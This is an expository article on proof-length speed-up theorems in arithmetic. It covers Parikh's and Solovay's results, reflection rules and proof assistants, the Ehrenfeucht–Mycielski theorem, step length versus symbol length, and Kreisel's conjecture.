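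Logicians also use consistency statements to study axioms from ordinary mathematics. *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size over a weak base theory* (2026) shows that adding a weakened form of Ramsey's theorem for pairs, a result about colourings of infinite sets, to a weak theory produces a non-elementary speed-up. The sentences with the shorter proofs state that a weak arithmetic has no contradiction of length up to a tower of twos.

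Some speed-ups apply to sentences in simpler languages that do not mention proofs. In *Speedups for elementary geometry and Presburger arithmetic*, Pakhomov (2020) proves a speed-up for sentences about the natural numbers that use addition but not multiplication. If a theory T with enough arithmetic proves that a theory U is consistent, and U contains some basic axioms for addition, then T has a speed-up of 2^(x^ε) over U on these sentences, for some ε > 0. Pakhomov proves a similar result for elementary geometry.

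The savings for addition cannot be nearly as large as those for Con_T(f(n)). Pakhomov notes that, in one standard axiom system for addition, every true sentence of s symbols has a proof whose length is at most a triple exponential in a power of s. No stronger theory can therefore have a non-elementary speed-up over that system.

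## Why can it be easier to prove that a proof exists than to give it?

PA has no short proof of Φ, the sentence "This sentence has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols". But it does have a short proof that Φ has a PA-proof. Rohit Parikh discovered gaps of this kind in 1971, in the paper that also introduced his theory of feasible numbers. Write Pr for Pr_PA. According to Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, any primitive recursive gap is possible. That is, for every primitive recursive function g, PA has a theorem A with

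‖A‖_PA > g(‖Pr(A)‖_PA).

A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The tower function is an example. *Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic* (1992) states the theorem for every consistent extension of PA whose theorems a program can list.

### A proof by cases

Solovay proves Pr(Φ) in PA with an argument that takes only a few lines:

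1. Either Φ has a PA-proof of fewer than N symbols, or it does not.
2. If it does, then Φ has a PA-proof.
3. If it does not, then PA can prove this by checking every string of fewer than N symbols. PA also proves that Φ follows, so Φ has a PA-proof.
4. So Φ has a PA-proof in either case.

Line 3 describes the long calculation without carrying it out. As in the short proof of Φ from Con(PA), a single general argument covers every N. When N is a tower of 999 twos, Solovay puts the code of the whole argument below a tower of nine twos. This bound is loose, since any proof a person could write down has a code below a tower of six twos. By contrast, every proof of Φ itself has a code of at least N.

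The argument does not need the axiom Con(PA). The short proof of Φ in PA + Con(PA) had to rule out the case in line 2, because Φ would then be false. A proof of Pr(Φ) does not have to rule it out, because if Φ had a short proof, PA would be inconsistent but Φ would still have a proof.

N can be f(n) for any increasing function f that PA proves total. Line 3 uses the totality of f, because the list of strings is finite only if f(n) exists. For large n, the proof of Pr(Φ) then has fewer than n symbols, like the short proof of Φ from Con(PA), while every proof of Φ in PA has at least f(n). This extends Parikh's theorem from primitive recursive functions to all functions that PA proves total. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018) state the result in this form in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*.

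The gap has a computable bound if PA proves only true Σ1 sentences, a property called Σ1-soundness. Given a number m, a program can list all PA-proofs of at most m symbols that end in a sentence of the form Pr(A), and search for the shortest proof of each A. Every search ends because Pr(A) is a Σ1 sentence that PA proves, so it is true. The length of the longest proof found is the bound. PA cannot prove that this program always finishes, since the bound would then be one of the functions that Parikh's gap exceeds.

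Pudlák uses the same division into cases for bounded consistency statements. Either T is inconsistent, and then it proves everything, or it is consistent, and then it can prove Con_T(n) by checking all proofs of at most n symbols. T can carry out this reasoning for all n at once, so it proves

for every n, Pr_T(Con_T(n)).

So Pr_T(Con_T(f(n))) has a T-proof of length at most a constant multiple of log n, although every T-proof of Con_T(f(n)) has at least f(n)^δ symbols.

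### Iterated provability

Parikh also extended the theorem to iterated statements such as Pr(Pr(A)), which states that PA proves that A has a proof. A similar sentence shows how a second level can help. Let A be a sentence for which PA proves

A if and only if Pr(A) has no PA-proof of fewer than N symbols.

PA has a short proof of Pr(Pr(A)), which considers two cases. If Pr(A) has a proof of fewer than N symbols, then Pr(Pr(A)) is true. If Pr(A) has no such proof, then A is true, and PA can prove A by checking every string of fewer than N symbols. PA can then verify that proof and so prove Pr(A), which makes Pr(Pr(A)) true.

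But Pr(A) has no short proof. If it had one, A would be false, and PA could prove the negation of A by checking the short proof of Pr(A). PA would then prove that both A and its negation have proofs, and so prove its own inconsistency, which no Σ1-sound theory does. A has no very short proof either, because PA could verify such a proof, giving a proof of Pr(A) at most polynomially longer.

### The reflection rule

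The reflection rule lets us infer Φ from Pr(Φ), so adding one line to the four above gives a short proof of Φ. For the sentence with two levels, applying the rule twice takes us from Pr(Pr(A)) to A.

If PA is Σ1-sound, the rule shortens these proofs without adding any theorems. The reflection axioms include "if Pr(Φ), then Φ", so they shorten the proofs too, but they also prove new sentences.

| | PA with the reflection rule | PA with the local reflection schema |
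|---|---|---|
| Proof of Φ | short | short |
| New theorems | none, if PA is Σ1-sound | many, including Con(PA) |
| Computable bound on the savings | yes, if PA is Σ1-sound | no |

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if Pr(A), then A" only when it proves A, which may seem to conflict with the rule. In the 2007 exchange with Solovay, one participant asked whether such a rule would make a system prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Heck replied that a sufficiently strong system would be inconsistent if it proved "if A is provable in this system, then A" for every A.

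The rule applies only when Pr(A) has been proved, not merely assumed, so it does not prove these conditionals. If we could assume Pr(0 = 1), apply the rule to get 0 = 1, and then discharge the assumption, we would have proved "if Pr(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to Con(PA).

The rule must also be about provability in PA without the rule, as Harrison (1995) explains in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*. Suppose instead that a system S had a reflection rule for its own provability, including proofs that use the rule, and that Pr_S satisfied the usual conditions for Löb's theorem:

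1. S could verify that its own rule is available, so for every A it would prove "if Pr_S(Pr_S(A)), then Pr_S(A)".
2. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence Pr_S(A), S would prove Pr_S(A).
3. By the rule, S would prove A.

Since A could be 0 = 1, S would be inconsistent. We need a second provability formula, Pr_1, to reason about proofs that use the rule, then a third for proofs that use a rule based on Pr_1, and so on.

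The rule for removing Pr must apply only to sentences. PA proves "for every n, Pr(Con_PA(n))", so a rule that could also remove Pr inside the scope of "for every n" would immediately give Con(PA).

The rule assumes that if PA proves Pr(A), then A really has a proof. Σ1-soundness guarantees this, but PA cannot prove it, even for the sentence 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove "if Pr(Pr(0 = 1)), then Pr(0 = 1)" only if it also proved Pr(0 = 1), its own inconsistency. So anyone who adopts the rule relies on something that PA does not prove, even though the rule adds no theorems.

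Harrison also describes a version with two theories, where one infers A in T from a proof of Pr_T(A) in S. This adds no theorems to T as long as S is Σ1-sound, even if T is not.

### Parikh's theorem from Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem also leads to another proof of Parikh's theorem. Let g be an increasing primitive recursive function, and let B be a sentence that states of itself: "Some proof of Pr(B) has a length m such that every proof of B has more than g(m) symbols." It is not obvious whether B is true. *Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic* attributes Parikh's result to the fact that all such sentences are provable. One can show this as follows:

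1. PA proves "if Pr(Pr(B)), then Pr(B)". If B is true, PA proves it, because B is a Σ1 sentence. If B is false and Pr(B) has a proof of length m, then B has a proof of at most g(m) symbols.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Pr(B). Let m be the length of its shortest proof.
3. If B had a proof of at most g(m) symbols, then B would be false and PA could prove its negation. Since PA would also prove B, it would be inconsistent.
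4. So every proof of B has more than g(m) symbols. This makes B true, and PA can prove it by checking strings.

In work including *Much Shorter Proofs* (1989), Dick de Jongh and Franco Montagna studied such sentences with modal logic, in which a box in front of a formula stands for "it is provable that". They characterised the self-referential conditions expressible in a suitable modal language for which every sentence that ascribes the condition to itself is provable. Parikh's theorem is a special case. In *Provable Fixed Points in IΔ0 + Ω1* (1991), Carbone carried over enough of their results to a theory much weaker than PA to obtain Parikh's shortening of proofs there. Per Lindström later worked out the modal laws relating ordinary provability to provability with the reflection rule, which *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) calls Parikh provability.

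### Very large powers of two

The theory Carbone studied, IΔ0 + Ω1, also has an example that does not mention proofs. The theory has induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. It cannot prove that 2^x exists for every x, but it can prove that slower-growing functions such as x^(log x) are total.

Let t(n) be a tower of n twos, and consider the sentence "t(t(n)) exists". For n = 3, this states that there is a tower of 16 twos, and for n = 4, a tower of 65,536 twos. Pudlák reports a 1993 theorem of Petr Hájek, Montagna and himself on how hard these sentences are to prove in IΔ0 + Ω1:

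- A proof that the sentence is provable needs at most a fixed power of n symbols.
- A proof of the sentence itself needs at least a constant times t(n) symbols.

The gap depends on the theory being weak. PA proves that the tower function is total, so it has short proofs of all these sentences.

### Provability from true Π1 sentences

Kolmakov and Beklemishev replace Pr with a broader notion, 1-provability. A sentence is 1-provable in T if it follows from T together with all true Π1 sentences. No program can decide which Π1 sentences are true, so no program can check every such derivation. But a program can check an ordinary proof in PA that a sentence is 1-provable.

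Accepting every sentence that PA proves to be 1-provable does add theorems, including Con(PA). If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence and so is 1-provable. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(PA). The same method works for every local reflection axiom "if Pr(A), then A". If Pr(A) is true, then A is provable, and so is the conditional. If Pr(A) is false, the negation of Pr(A) is a true Π1 sentence that implies the conditional.

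Kolmakov and Beklemishev show that the sentences obtained in this way are exactly the theorems of PA with local reflection added repeatedly, through all stages below the ordinal ε0. For elementary arithmetic (EA), which has exponentiation but induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers, adding local reflection once is enough.

Proving that a sentence is 1-provable can take far fewer symbols than deriving it from the local reflection axioms, even though both methods establish the same sentences. For certain sentences A_n, EA has a proof of length polynomial in n that A_n is 1-provable, while every proof of A_n from EA and its local reflection axioms has at least t(n)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

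### Reflection in proof assistants

Solovay was answering a practical question from Rob Arthan. Nuprl, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them), had a rule for inferring P from a theorem stating that P is provable. Arthan asked whether, for any factor N, PA has a theorem P such that Pr(P) has a proof N times shorter than any proof of P. Solovay showed that it does, and that the difference in length can be far greater than any constant factor.

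Harrison's 1995 survey describes how such a rule could be useful. A user writes a fast program D that recognises theorems of some kind, and proves once that whenever D accepts a sentence, the sentence has a proof. The user can then run D and apply the rule instead of writing out each proof. For example, in the logic whose only connective is "if and only if", a formula is provable exactly when every variable occurs an even number of times. Counting how often each variable occurs is much simpler than deriving the formula step by step.

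The alternative is to let users program any proof method but make every method derive its results using a few basic rules. HOL, the proof assistant Harrison was most concerned with, had eight such rules. A mistake in a user's program may stop it from finding a proof but cannot make it produce a false theorem.

Harrison doubted that reflection would bring much practical benefit over this approach. As a hard test, Harrison implemented binary decision diagrams, a method for handling large logical formulas, using only HOL's basic rules. This version was about 40 times slower than a direct program, which is a large gap but far smaller than those in Parikh's theorem. Harrison knew of sentences whose shortest proofs are too long to write, but found no sign that they come up in mathematics or in checking hardware and software. A system with reflection added would also have such sentences of its own.

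Another engineering problem was that D has to run as ordinary compiled code to be fast, but existing systems verified only an abstract description of it and then trusted a simple translation. By Harrison's account, only one major assistant, NQTHM, had used reflection in practice by 1995, and its users rarely took advantage of it. The Nuprl researchers had designed two ways around the problem with Löb's theorem, one with an infinite series of logics and one with numbered levels for uses of the rule, but Harrison knew of no applications of either. In a 1995 mailing-list message, *Re: Paper on reflection*, he added that reflection usually makes the implementation part of the logic's definition, whereas a system like HOL keeps the definition of its logic simple.

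Solovay's later answer does not settle this dispute, because Φ is the kind of artificial sentence that Harrison had set aside. Verified programs did become important in practice, though often without a reflection rule. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, written in the proof assistant Coq, ran such programs inside the logic. Coq accepts the result of a calculation without a written proof of each step, so the written proof is short, but the computer still has to do the calculation. By contrast, a proof of Φ by the reflection rule is both short and quick to check.

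## Does any new axiom shorten proofs this much?

*Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, a two-page note by Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), proves that almost any sentence unprovable in T shortens proofs enormously when added as an axiom. The sentence does not have to express trust in T the way Con(T) and the reflection principles do.

### The theorem and its proof

A theory is decidable if a program can determine, for any given sentence, whether the theory proves it. The theorem concerns a theory T and a sentence α. If T + not-α is undecidable, then no computable function f satisfies

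‖φ‖_T ≤ f(‖φ‖_(T+α))

for every φ that T proves. So T + α has speed-up f over T for every computable f.

Pudlák proves this in a few lines, using sentences of the form "α or φ". Each has a two-line proof in T + α: state the axiom α, then infer "α or φ". If φ has s symbols, this proof has s + c symbols, where c depends only on α. The same proof works for any φ, so it is equally short whether φ is trivial, very hard to prove, or false.

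In T, these sentences can be much harder to prove. T proves "α or φ" exactly when T + not-α proves φ. In one direction, φ follows from "α or φ" and not-α. In the other, a proof of φ from not-α gives a T-proof of "if not-α, then φ", which is equivalent to "α or φ".

Now suppose that a computable bound f did exist. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we could replace f(n) with the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(n). A program could then decide whether T + not-α proves a given sentence φ:

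1. Count the symbols in φ to get s, and compute f(s + c).
2. Check every string of at most f(s + c) symbols to see whether it is a T-proof of "α or φ".
3. If one of them is, answer yes. Otherwise, answer no.

The answer "no" is correct because "α or φ" has a proof of s + c symbols in T + α. If the sentence were also provable in T, it would have a proof there of at most f(s + c) symbols, and the search would have found it. But T + not-α is undecidable, so no such program exists, and therefore no such f exists.

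### Every proper extension

The theorem applies widely because every consistent theory U that contains Q is undecidable. Suppose a program could decide what U proves. Let D be the set of codes of formulas A(x) such that U does not prove A(a), where a is the code of A(x). Then D would be computable, so there would be a formula B(x) for which Q proves B(n) whenever n is in D and refutes B(n) whenever it is not. Let b be the code of B(x). If U proves B(b), then b is not in D, so Q refutes B(b) and U is inconsistent. If U does not prove B(b), then b is in D, so Q proves B(b), and so does U. Both cases are impossible, so no such program exists.

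Let T be a theory that contains Q and has a checkable list of axioms, and let α be any sentence that T does not prove. Then T + not-α is consistent, so it is undecidable, and the theorem applies. More generally, let S be any proper extension of T, which proves everything T proves and at least one more sentence α. S has a fixed proof of α, and adding one line to it proves "α or φ". So every proper extension of T has speed-up over T beyond every computable function.

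Saitou and Noguchi checked a version of this corollary in Lean. Their version covers every T that contains IΣ1, the part of PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas, and every sentence that T does not prove. They measure a proof by its code number. As an example, they show that T has a theorem whose smallest proof code in the extended theory is less than the logarithm of its smallest proof code in T.

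### False axioms

An axiom that has nothing to do with proofs or consistency can also shorten proofs this much. Q cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers, so for any computable function, adding this law to Q shortens some proofs by more than that function allows.

The new axiom does not have to be true either. Not-Con(PA), the sentence stating that PA is inconsistent, is false, and PA does not prove it because PA is sound. By the corollary, PA + not-Con(PA) has speed-up over PA beyond every computable function, just as PA + Con(PA) does. PA + not-Con(PA) is also consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, so the shorter proofs do not come from a contradiction.

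For example, given a numbering of all computer programs, let H_n be the sentence "PA is inconsistent, or program n eventually halts".

| | Program n halts | Program n runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| Is H_n true? | Yes | No |
| Proof in PA | Exists, for example by tracing the run step by step | None |
| Proof in PA + not-Con(PA) | Two lines | The same two lines |

If some computable function f gave an upper bound on the length of the shortest PA-proof of H_n from the length of the two-line proof, we could find out whether program n halts by searching for a PA-proof of H_n up to that bound. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every n. So for any computable f, there are halting programs for which the shortest PA-proof of H_n is longer than f(k), where k is the length of the two-line proof.

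The two-line proof doesn't help someone find out whether H_n is true, since it also "proves" H_n for programs that never halt. Nor is there a general way to tell which conclusions T could prove without the new axiom. *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (Carl, 2014) derives from the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem that, if T + not-α is undecidable, no program can take a proof in T + α and determine whether T alone proves its conclusion. This holds even for axioms that mathematicians use every day, so no program can decide which theorems of set theory with the axiom of choice are provable without it, or how much induction a given theorem of PA needs.

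When T neither proves nor refutes α, adding either α or not-α as an axiom shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. At least one of the two is false, so the size of the speed-up cannot be evidence that an axiom is true. The most extreme example of a false axiom that shortens proofs is 0 = 1, which gives a short proof of every sentence.

### How useful are the shorter proofs?

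The sentences in the argument are disjunctions that contain α itself, so they are trivial to prove once α is an axiom. The theorem therefore does not show that α shortens the proof of anything we would want to prove. For example, someone studying program n would want a proof that it halts, and the argument gives no reason to expect that adding not-Con(PA) makes this easier to prove.

For each computable f, the theorem guarantees that infinitely many theorems of T have proofs that shrink by more than f, but these may be very rare, so it doesn't show that typical proofs get shorter. The axiom doesn't help with 1 + 1 = 2, which already has a short proof. Even a disjunction "α or φ" has a short proof in T if φ follows easily from not-α. In the 1960s, Manuel Blum proved a theorem about computation that is stronger in this respect. As van Emde Boas (1975) explains in *Ten Years of Speedup*, there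 are computable functions for which every program has an alternative that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

For a particular f, such as the tower function, a program can find an example by going through the theorems of T and comparing their shortest proofs in the two theories. But the program could recognise the example only after finding its enormous T-proof.

Pudlák nevertheless calls speed-up theorems "rather disturbing" for anyone who hopes to show that a particular statement has no short proof. Suppose someone showed that standard set theory has no proof of P ≠ NP short enough to write down. This would explain why nobody had found a proof in that theory, but there might still be a short proof in set theory plus a plausible axiom, such as one stating that set theory is consistent. Pudlák concludes that it is worth studying weak theories too, and asking which of them suit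 which problems.

### Why explicit examples have smaller savings

Compared with the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, the theorem about Con(T) gives smaller savings but identifies the sentences.

| | Any α that T does not prove | Con(T) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with shorter proofs | some of the disjunctions "α or φ" | Con_T(f(n)), for all large n |
| Size of the speed-up | beyond every computable function | at least f, for each suitable f that T proves total |
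| Can a program tell which sentences in the family T proves? | No | Yes, T proves all of them |

No choice of sentences avoids this trade-off. Suppose T proves every sentence in some family, and a program can recognise the family's members. Every search for a T-proof of a member then succeeds, so the savings have a computable bound for the same reason as Parikh's gap. We can choose a different family for each f, but no single family of this kind has savings beyond every computable function. The savings for the disjunctions have no computable bound only because no program can decide which of them T proves.

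Within that limit, recognisable families of theorems can still need proofs as long as we like. Hartmanis's *On effective speed-up and long proofs of trivial theorems in formal theories* (1976) studied theorems that are "trivially true", meaning that a program can recognise them without finding their proofs. Calude and Staiger derive a version for symbol length, in which, for every computable f, we can construct an infinite set of theorems and a program that recognises them, such that each theorem's shortest proof has at least f(m) symbols, where m is the memory the program needs to accept it. This assumes that T's theorems form a creative set, which means that we can translate membership in any other set that a program can list into a question about what T proves. PA and standard set theory both satisfy this condition.

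Putting f(n) in place of N in the self-referential sentence Φ gives another recognisable family of theorems with very long proofs in PA.

### When do the savings have a computable bound?

Let S be a consistent theory that extends a theory T, and call a sentence new if S proves it but T does not. Solomon (1978), in *Some results on measure independent Gödel speed-ups*, showed that the speed-up of S over T exceeds every computable function exactly when no program can list the new sentences.

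Both directions have short proofs:

- Suppose that a program can list the new sentences. To bound the savings for S-proofs of at most n symbols, go through all these proofs and run two searches for each conclusion, one for a T-proof and one for the sentence's appearance on the list. One of the searches must succeed. The length of the longest T-proof found is the bound.
- Suppose that a computable function f bounds the savings. Go through all S-proofs, and for each one, check whether its conclusion has a T-proof of at most f(n) symbols, where n is the length of the S-proof. If not, the sentence is new, so add it to the list.

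These arguments work for any measure of length that lets a program list all the proofs up to a given length, such as symbol length or code number. They don't work for step length, because infinitely many proofs can have the same number of steps. Richard Statman and Buss used other methods to prove a related theorem for step length.

If S has no new theorems, the empty list is complete, so the savings have a computable bound. This is why the savings from the reflection rule have such a bound when PA is Σ1-sound, while those from the reflection axioms do not. The savings also have a computable bound whenever T is decidable, because a program can then list the new theorems by testing whether T proves each theorem of S. For example, the theory of addition without multiplication is decidable. *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2025) compares two standard sets of axioms for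 it, one with induction and one with axioms about remainders. The version with induction has a speed-up of 2^(2^(x^ε)) over the other, for some ε > 0, which is large but computable.

Other results concern savings on a limited set of sentences. Di Paola (1975), in *A theorem on shortening the length of proof in formal systems of arithmetic*, added a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes and studied its effect on proofs of the sentences F(n), where T proves F(n) exactly when n belongs to a given set that a program can list. The sentences H_n are an example, where the given set is the set of halting programs. Royer (1989), in *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups*, gave a general criterion. Let A be a set of theorems of T. On the sentences in A, S has speed-up over T beyond every computable function exactly when no program can list a set that includes every new sentence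 and no member of A. When A contains all the theorems of T, this is equivalent to Solomon's condition.

Royer's criterion reveals a difference between Con(PA) and its negation. PA + not-Con(PA) proves no new Π1 sentences:

1. Suppose that it proves a Π1 sentence π. Then PA + not-π proves Con(PA).
2. Not-π is a Σ1 sentence, so PA + not-π also proves that PA proves not-π.
3. If PA is consistent and proves not-π, it does not prove π. So PA + not-π proves that PA does not prove π, which amounts to its own consistency.
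4. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + not-π is inconsistent, so PA already proves π.

A program can list every sentence that is not Π1 in form. This list includes every new sentence and no Π1 theorem of PA, so a computable function bounds how much not-Con(PA) shortens proofs of Π1 theorems.

No computable function bounds how much Con(PA) shortens proofs of Π1 sentences. Take the disjunctions "Con(PA) or π", where π is a Π1 sentence. A short rewriting turns each disjunction into a Π1 sentence, and each has a two-line proof in PA + Con(PA). PA proves such a disjunction exactly when PA + not-Con(PA) proves π, which by the argument above is exactly when PA proves π. A computable bound would therefore let a program decide which Π1 sentences PA proves, and no program can do this.

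Even this more selective test does not separate true axioms from false ones. The sentence "PA is consistent, but PA + Con(PA) is not" is false, yet adding it to PA gives a consistent theory. It implies Con(PA), so it shortens proofs of Π1 sentences at least as much as Con(PA) does, apart from a constant number of symbols.

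## Does it matter whether length is counted in symbols or in steps?

The speed-up theorems for Con(T) and for arbitrary new axioms measure proof length in symbols, whereas Gödel's 1936 note measures it in steps. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, reports hearing from the logician Georg Kreisel that Gödel had meant symbols. The choice matters because savings in steps can exceed any possible savings in symbols, and they depend much more on how the axioms are written.

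### Infinitely many proofs with the same number of steps

Only finitely many proofs have k symbols, but infinitely many can have k steps, because a step can contain a formula of any size. For example, many systems of logic take every formula of the form P → (Q → P) as an axiom, where the arrow means "if … then", so each of these infinitely many formulas has a one-step proof.

When length means symbols, some function always bounds how much S can shorten proofs in T, even if no program can compute it. Only finitely many S-proofs have at most n symbols, so they prove only finitely many theorems of T. Each of these theorems has a shortest proof in T, and the bound for n is the length of the longest of these T-proofs. When length means steps, there may be no such function. S has unbounded step speed-up over T if, for some fixed k, S proves infinitely many theorems of T in at most k steps each,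 but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove each of them in T.

Work on step length usually writes numerals in the S…S0 notation. Let S^m(0) stand for the numeral with m copies of S. In PA, the proof of S^n(0) + S^m(0) = S^(n+m)(0) takes the same number of steps however large n and m are:

1. For the given m, let F(x) be the formula x + S^m(0) = S^m(x).
2. F(0) follows from the general law 0 + y = y.
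3. Assume F(x). Then S(x) + S^m(0) = S(x + S^m(0)) = S(S^m(x)). This last term is the same string of symbols as S^m(S(x)), so F(S(x)) holds.
4. By induction, F(x) holds for every x. Putting S^n(0) for x gives the sum.

Proving the sum of a million and a million therefore takes as many steps as proving the sum of 2 and 3, although the proof has millions of symbols. It follows that a fixed number of steps is also enough to prove that any given even number is even. Hrubeš (2008) credits this result to Yukami in *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle*.

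### Axioms that make every proof three lines long

A trick due to William Craig shows that step length means nothing without some restriction on the axioms. Whenever k is the code of a PA-proof of A, take as an axiom the sentence

A and S^k(0) = S^k(0).

A program can recognise these axioms by counting the copies of S, decoding the number and checking the proof. They have the same theorems as PA, but Buss explains that every theorem now has a proof with a constant number of lines. The first line is the axiom, the second is "if A and S^k(0) = S^k(0), then A", and the third is A itself. No theory can have a large step speed-up over this version of PA, so Gödel's claim is false for it. The trick makes proofs longer in symbols, because the numeral for k is exponentially longer than the proof it codes.

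To rule out such axioms, Rohit Parikh stated his results for schematic systems. These have finitely many axiom schemes and rules, such as the induction scheme and modus ponens, the rule that infers Q from P and P → Q. A scheme may have side conditions, but only of a few simple kinds, such as "x does not occur free in P". Krajíček points out that without this limit any theory would count as schematic, because it could have the single scheme R with the side condition that R is a theorem.

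Ordinary choices of axioms still affect the number of steps. Induction in PA can be replaced, without changing the theorems, by the minimality principle, which states that if some number has a property, there is a least such number. But Hrubeš shows that with this principle and finitely many axioms for equality, no fixed number of steps is enough to prove every true sum. The version with induction therefore has unbounded step speed-up over the version with minimality.

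When length is counted in symbols, the savings between two sets of axioms for the same theory have a computable bound, but they can still be large. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) compares two natural sets of axioms for the algebra of the real numbers. The set with a least upper bound axiom for every formula has at least a double exponential speed-up over the set that avoids formulas of unbounded quantifier depth.

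### Parikh's theorem

In *Some results on the length of proofs*, Parikh (1973) used the version of PA with predicates for sums and products, so that S is the only function symbol. He proved that if there is a number k such that, for every n, A(S^n(0)) has a proof of at most k steps in this version of PA, then it also proves "for every x, A(x)".

The bound k is essential. PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but PA does not prove the generalisation, Con(PA). By Parikh's theorem, no fixed number of steps is enough for all the proofs about particular numbers.

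The proof of the theorem replaces the infinitely many k-step proofs with finitely many skeletons. A skeleton lists which scheme or rule gives each line, and which earlier lines it uses, but leaves out the formulas. Santos and Kahle (2021), in *k-Provability in PA*, give an example that amounts to these five lines:

1. An instance of (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R)).
2. An instance of P → (Q → P).
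3. The result of modus ponens from lines 1 and 2.
4. Another instance of P → (Q → P).
5. The result of modus ponens from lines 3 and 4.

Finding the formulas that fit a skeleton is a unification problem, which means making two patterns identical by filling in their variables. Line 2 must match the left side of line 1, so R must be the same formula as P. Line 3 is then (P → Q) → (P → P). Line 4 must match P → Q, so Q must have the form Q′ → P. Line 5 is P → P. This skeleton therefore covers infinitely many proofs, and their conclusions are exactly the formulas of the form P → P.

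In outline, Parikh's argument runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many skeletons with at most k steps.
2. For each skeleton, unification fixes the logical structure that the lines must have. The terms remain to be found. Since S is the only function symbol, every term is S^i(0) or S^i(x) for some number i and variable x. Putting S^j(0) for x in S^i(x) gives S^(i+j)(0), so the conditions on the terms are equations about sums of unknown numbers.
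3. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition without multiplication, can express these conditions. It therefore has a formula B(n) that is true exactly when A(S^n(0)) has a proof of at most k steps.
4. Presburger arithmetic proves every true sentence in its language. If B(n) is true for every n, it proves "for every n, B(n)", and so does PA.
5. Unification also limits how complex the formulas in these proofs need to be. PA can therefore use a partial truth definition, as in its proofs of Con_PA(n), to show that these proofs have true conclusions. So PA proves "for every x, A(x)".

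The method also gives a program that decides whether a sentence has a k-step proof in this version of PA.

Parikh's version of Gödel's claim follows quickly. Second-order arithmetic proves "for every n, Con_PA(n)", and one substitution then gives any particular case, so a fixed number of steps is enough for every case. PA also proves each case, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them, because PA would then prove Con(PA) by Parikh's theorem, which is impossible. So second-order arithmetic has unbounded step speed-up over PA, and by the same argument so does PA + Con(PA).

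For these same sentences, the savings in symbols are only exponential, but the savings in steps exceed every function, computable or not.

### From steps to symbols

Krajíček found two ways to limit the size of a proof with k steps. The first limits its depth, the largest number of nested connectives and quantifiers in any of its formulas. In any schematic system, a sentence B with a k-step proof also has a k-step proof whose depth is at most a constant multiple of k plus the depth of B. The inferences don't depend on anything more deeply nested, so one can replace it with a simple formula.

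The second limit applies when the language has at most one function symbol, which takes a single argument, as in Parikh's version of PA. The unknown terms then correspond to whole-number solutions of linear equations, and a theorem from integer programming limits the size of the smallest solution. Krajíček concludes that the number of symbols needed is at most doubly exponential in k and the length of B.

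This turns lower bounds on symbols into lower bounds on steps. If a proof of B needs at least N symbols, it also needs at least a constant multiple of log log N steps, minus a correction for the length of B. Taking two logarithms removes only two levels from a tower of twos, so sentences such as Con_PA(f(n)), where f is the tower function, also need enormous numbers of steps. Krajíček used this to prove that every order of arithmetic has unbounded speed-up in steps over the order below it.

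The limit on depth gives a combinatorial example of speed-up, the Paris–Harrington principle, which strengthens the finite Ramsey theorem. PA proves the principle separately for each size of the coloured sets, but does not prove the general statement. Jeff Paris showed that the proofs for larger sets require induction for formulas with more alternating quantifiers. Deeper formulas require more steps, and Krajíček found that the number of steps for case k lies between two constant multiples of k. Second-order arithmetic proves the general statement, so it proves every case in a fixed number of steps. Since the limit on depth holds for any schematic system, this speed-up also occurs when + and × are function symbols.

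### Kreisel's conjecture

Kreisel conjectured that Parikh's theorem also holds for PA in its usual language, with + and × as function symbols. According to Cavagnetto's *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, the idea is that a short proof of A(S^n(0)) for a large n cannot use all the information in the numeral, so it should also work for other numbers. Hrubeš notes that this intuition is unreliable. The proof that a large even number is even has few steps but does not carry over to odd numbers.

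Parikh's argument fails in the usual language because terms can branch, as in (x + y) × S(z), so matching them no longer reduces to adding numbers. Santos and Kahle note that no program can decide whether a given formula has a proof with a given skeleton in this version of PA. They describe it as an open problem whether a program can decide if a formula has a proof of at most k steps.

The answer to Kreisel's question is known for several close relatives of PA:

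- The conjecture is true if S and + are function symbols and multiplication is a predicate. Hrubeš credits this to Parikh and Miyatake.
- It is true for PA with the minimality principle and finitely many axioms for equality, and remains true if one adds any finite number of function symbols and axioms. This is Hrubeš's own theorem.
- *The Kreisel length-of-proof problem* proves it for PA with a modified logic. Instead of passing from "for every x, P(x)" to P(t) in one step, a proof must build up either the formula P or the term t piece by piece.
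- It is false if one adds a function symbol for subtraction. Hrubeš (2007), in *Theories very close to PA where Kreisel's Conjecture is false*, shows that it even fails if one adds a function symbol and assumes nothing about it.

Matthias Baaz announced a proof for the usual language in the 1980s, but *On Notions of Provability* (Santos 2023) still lists the conjecture as open.

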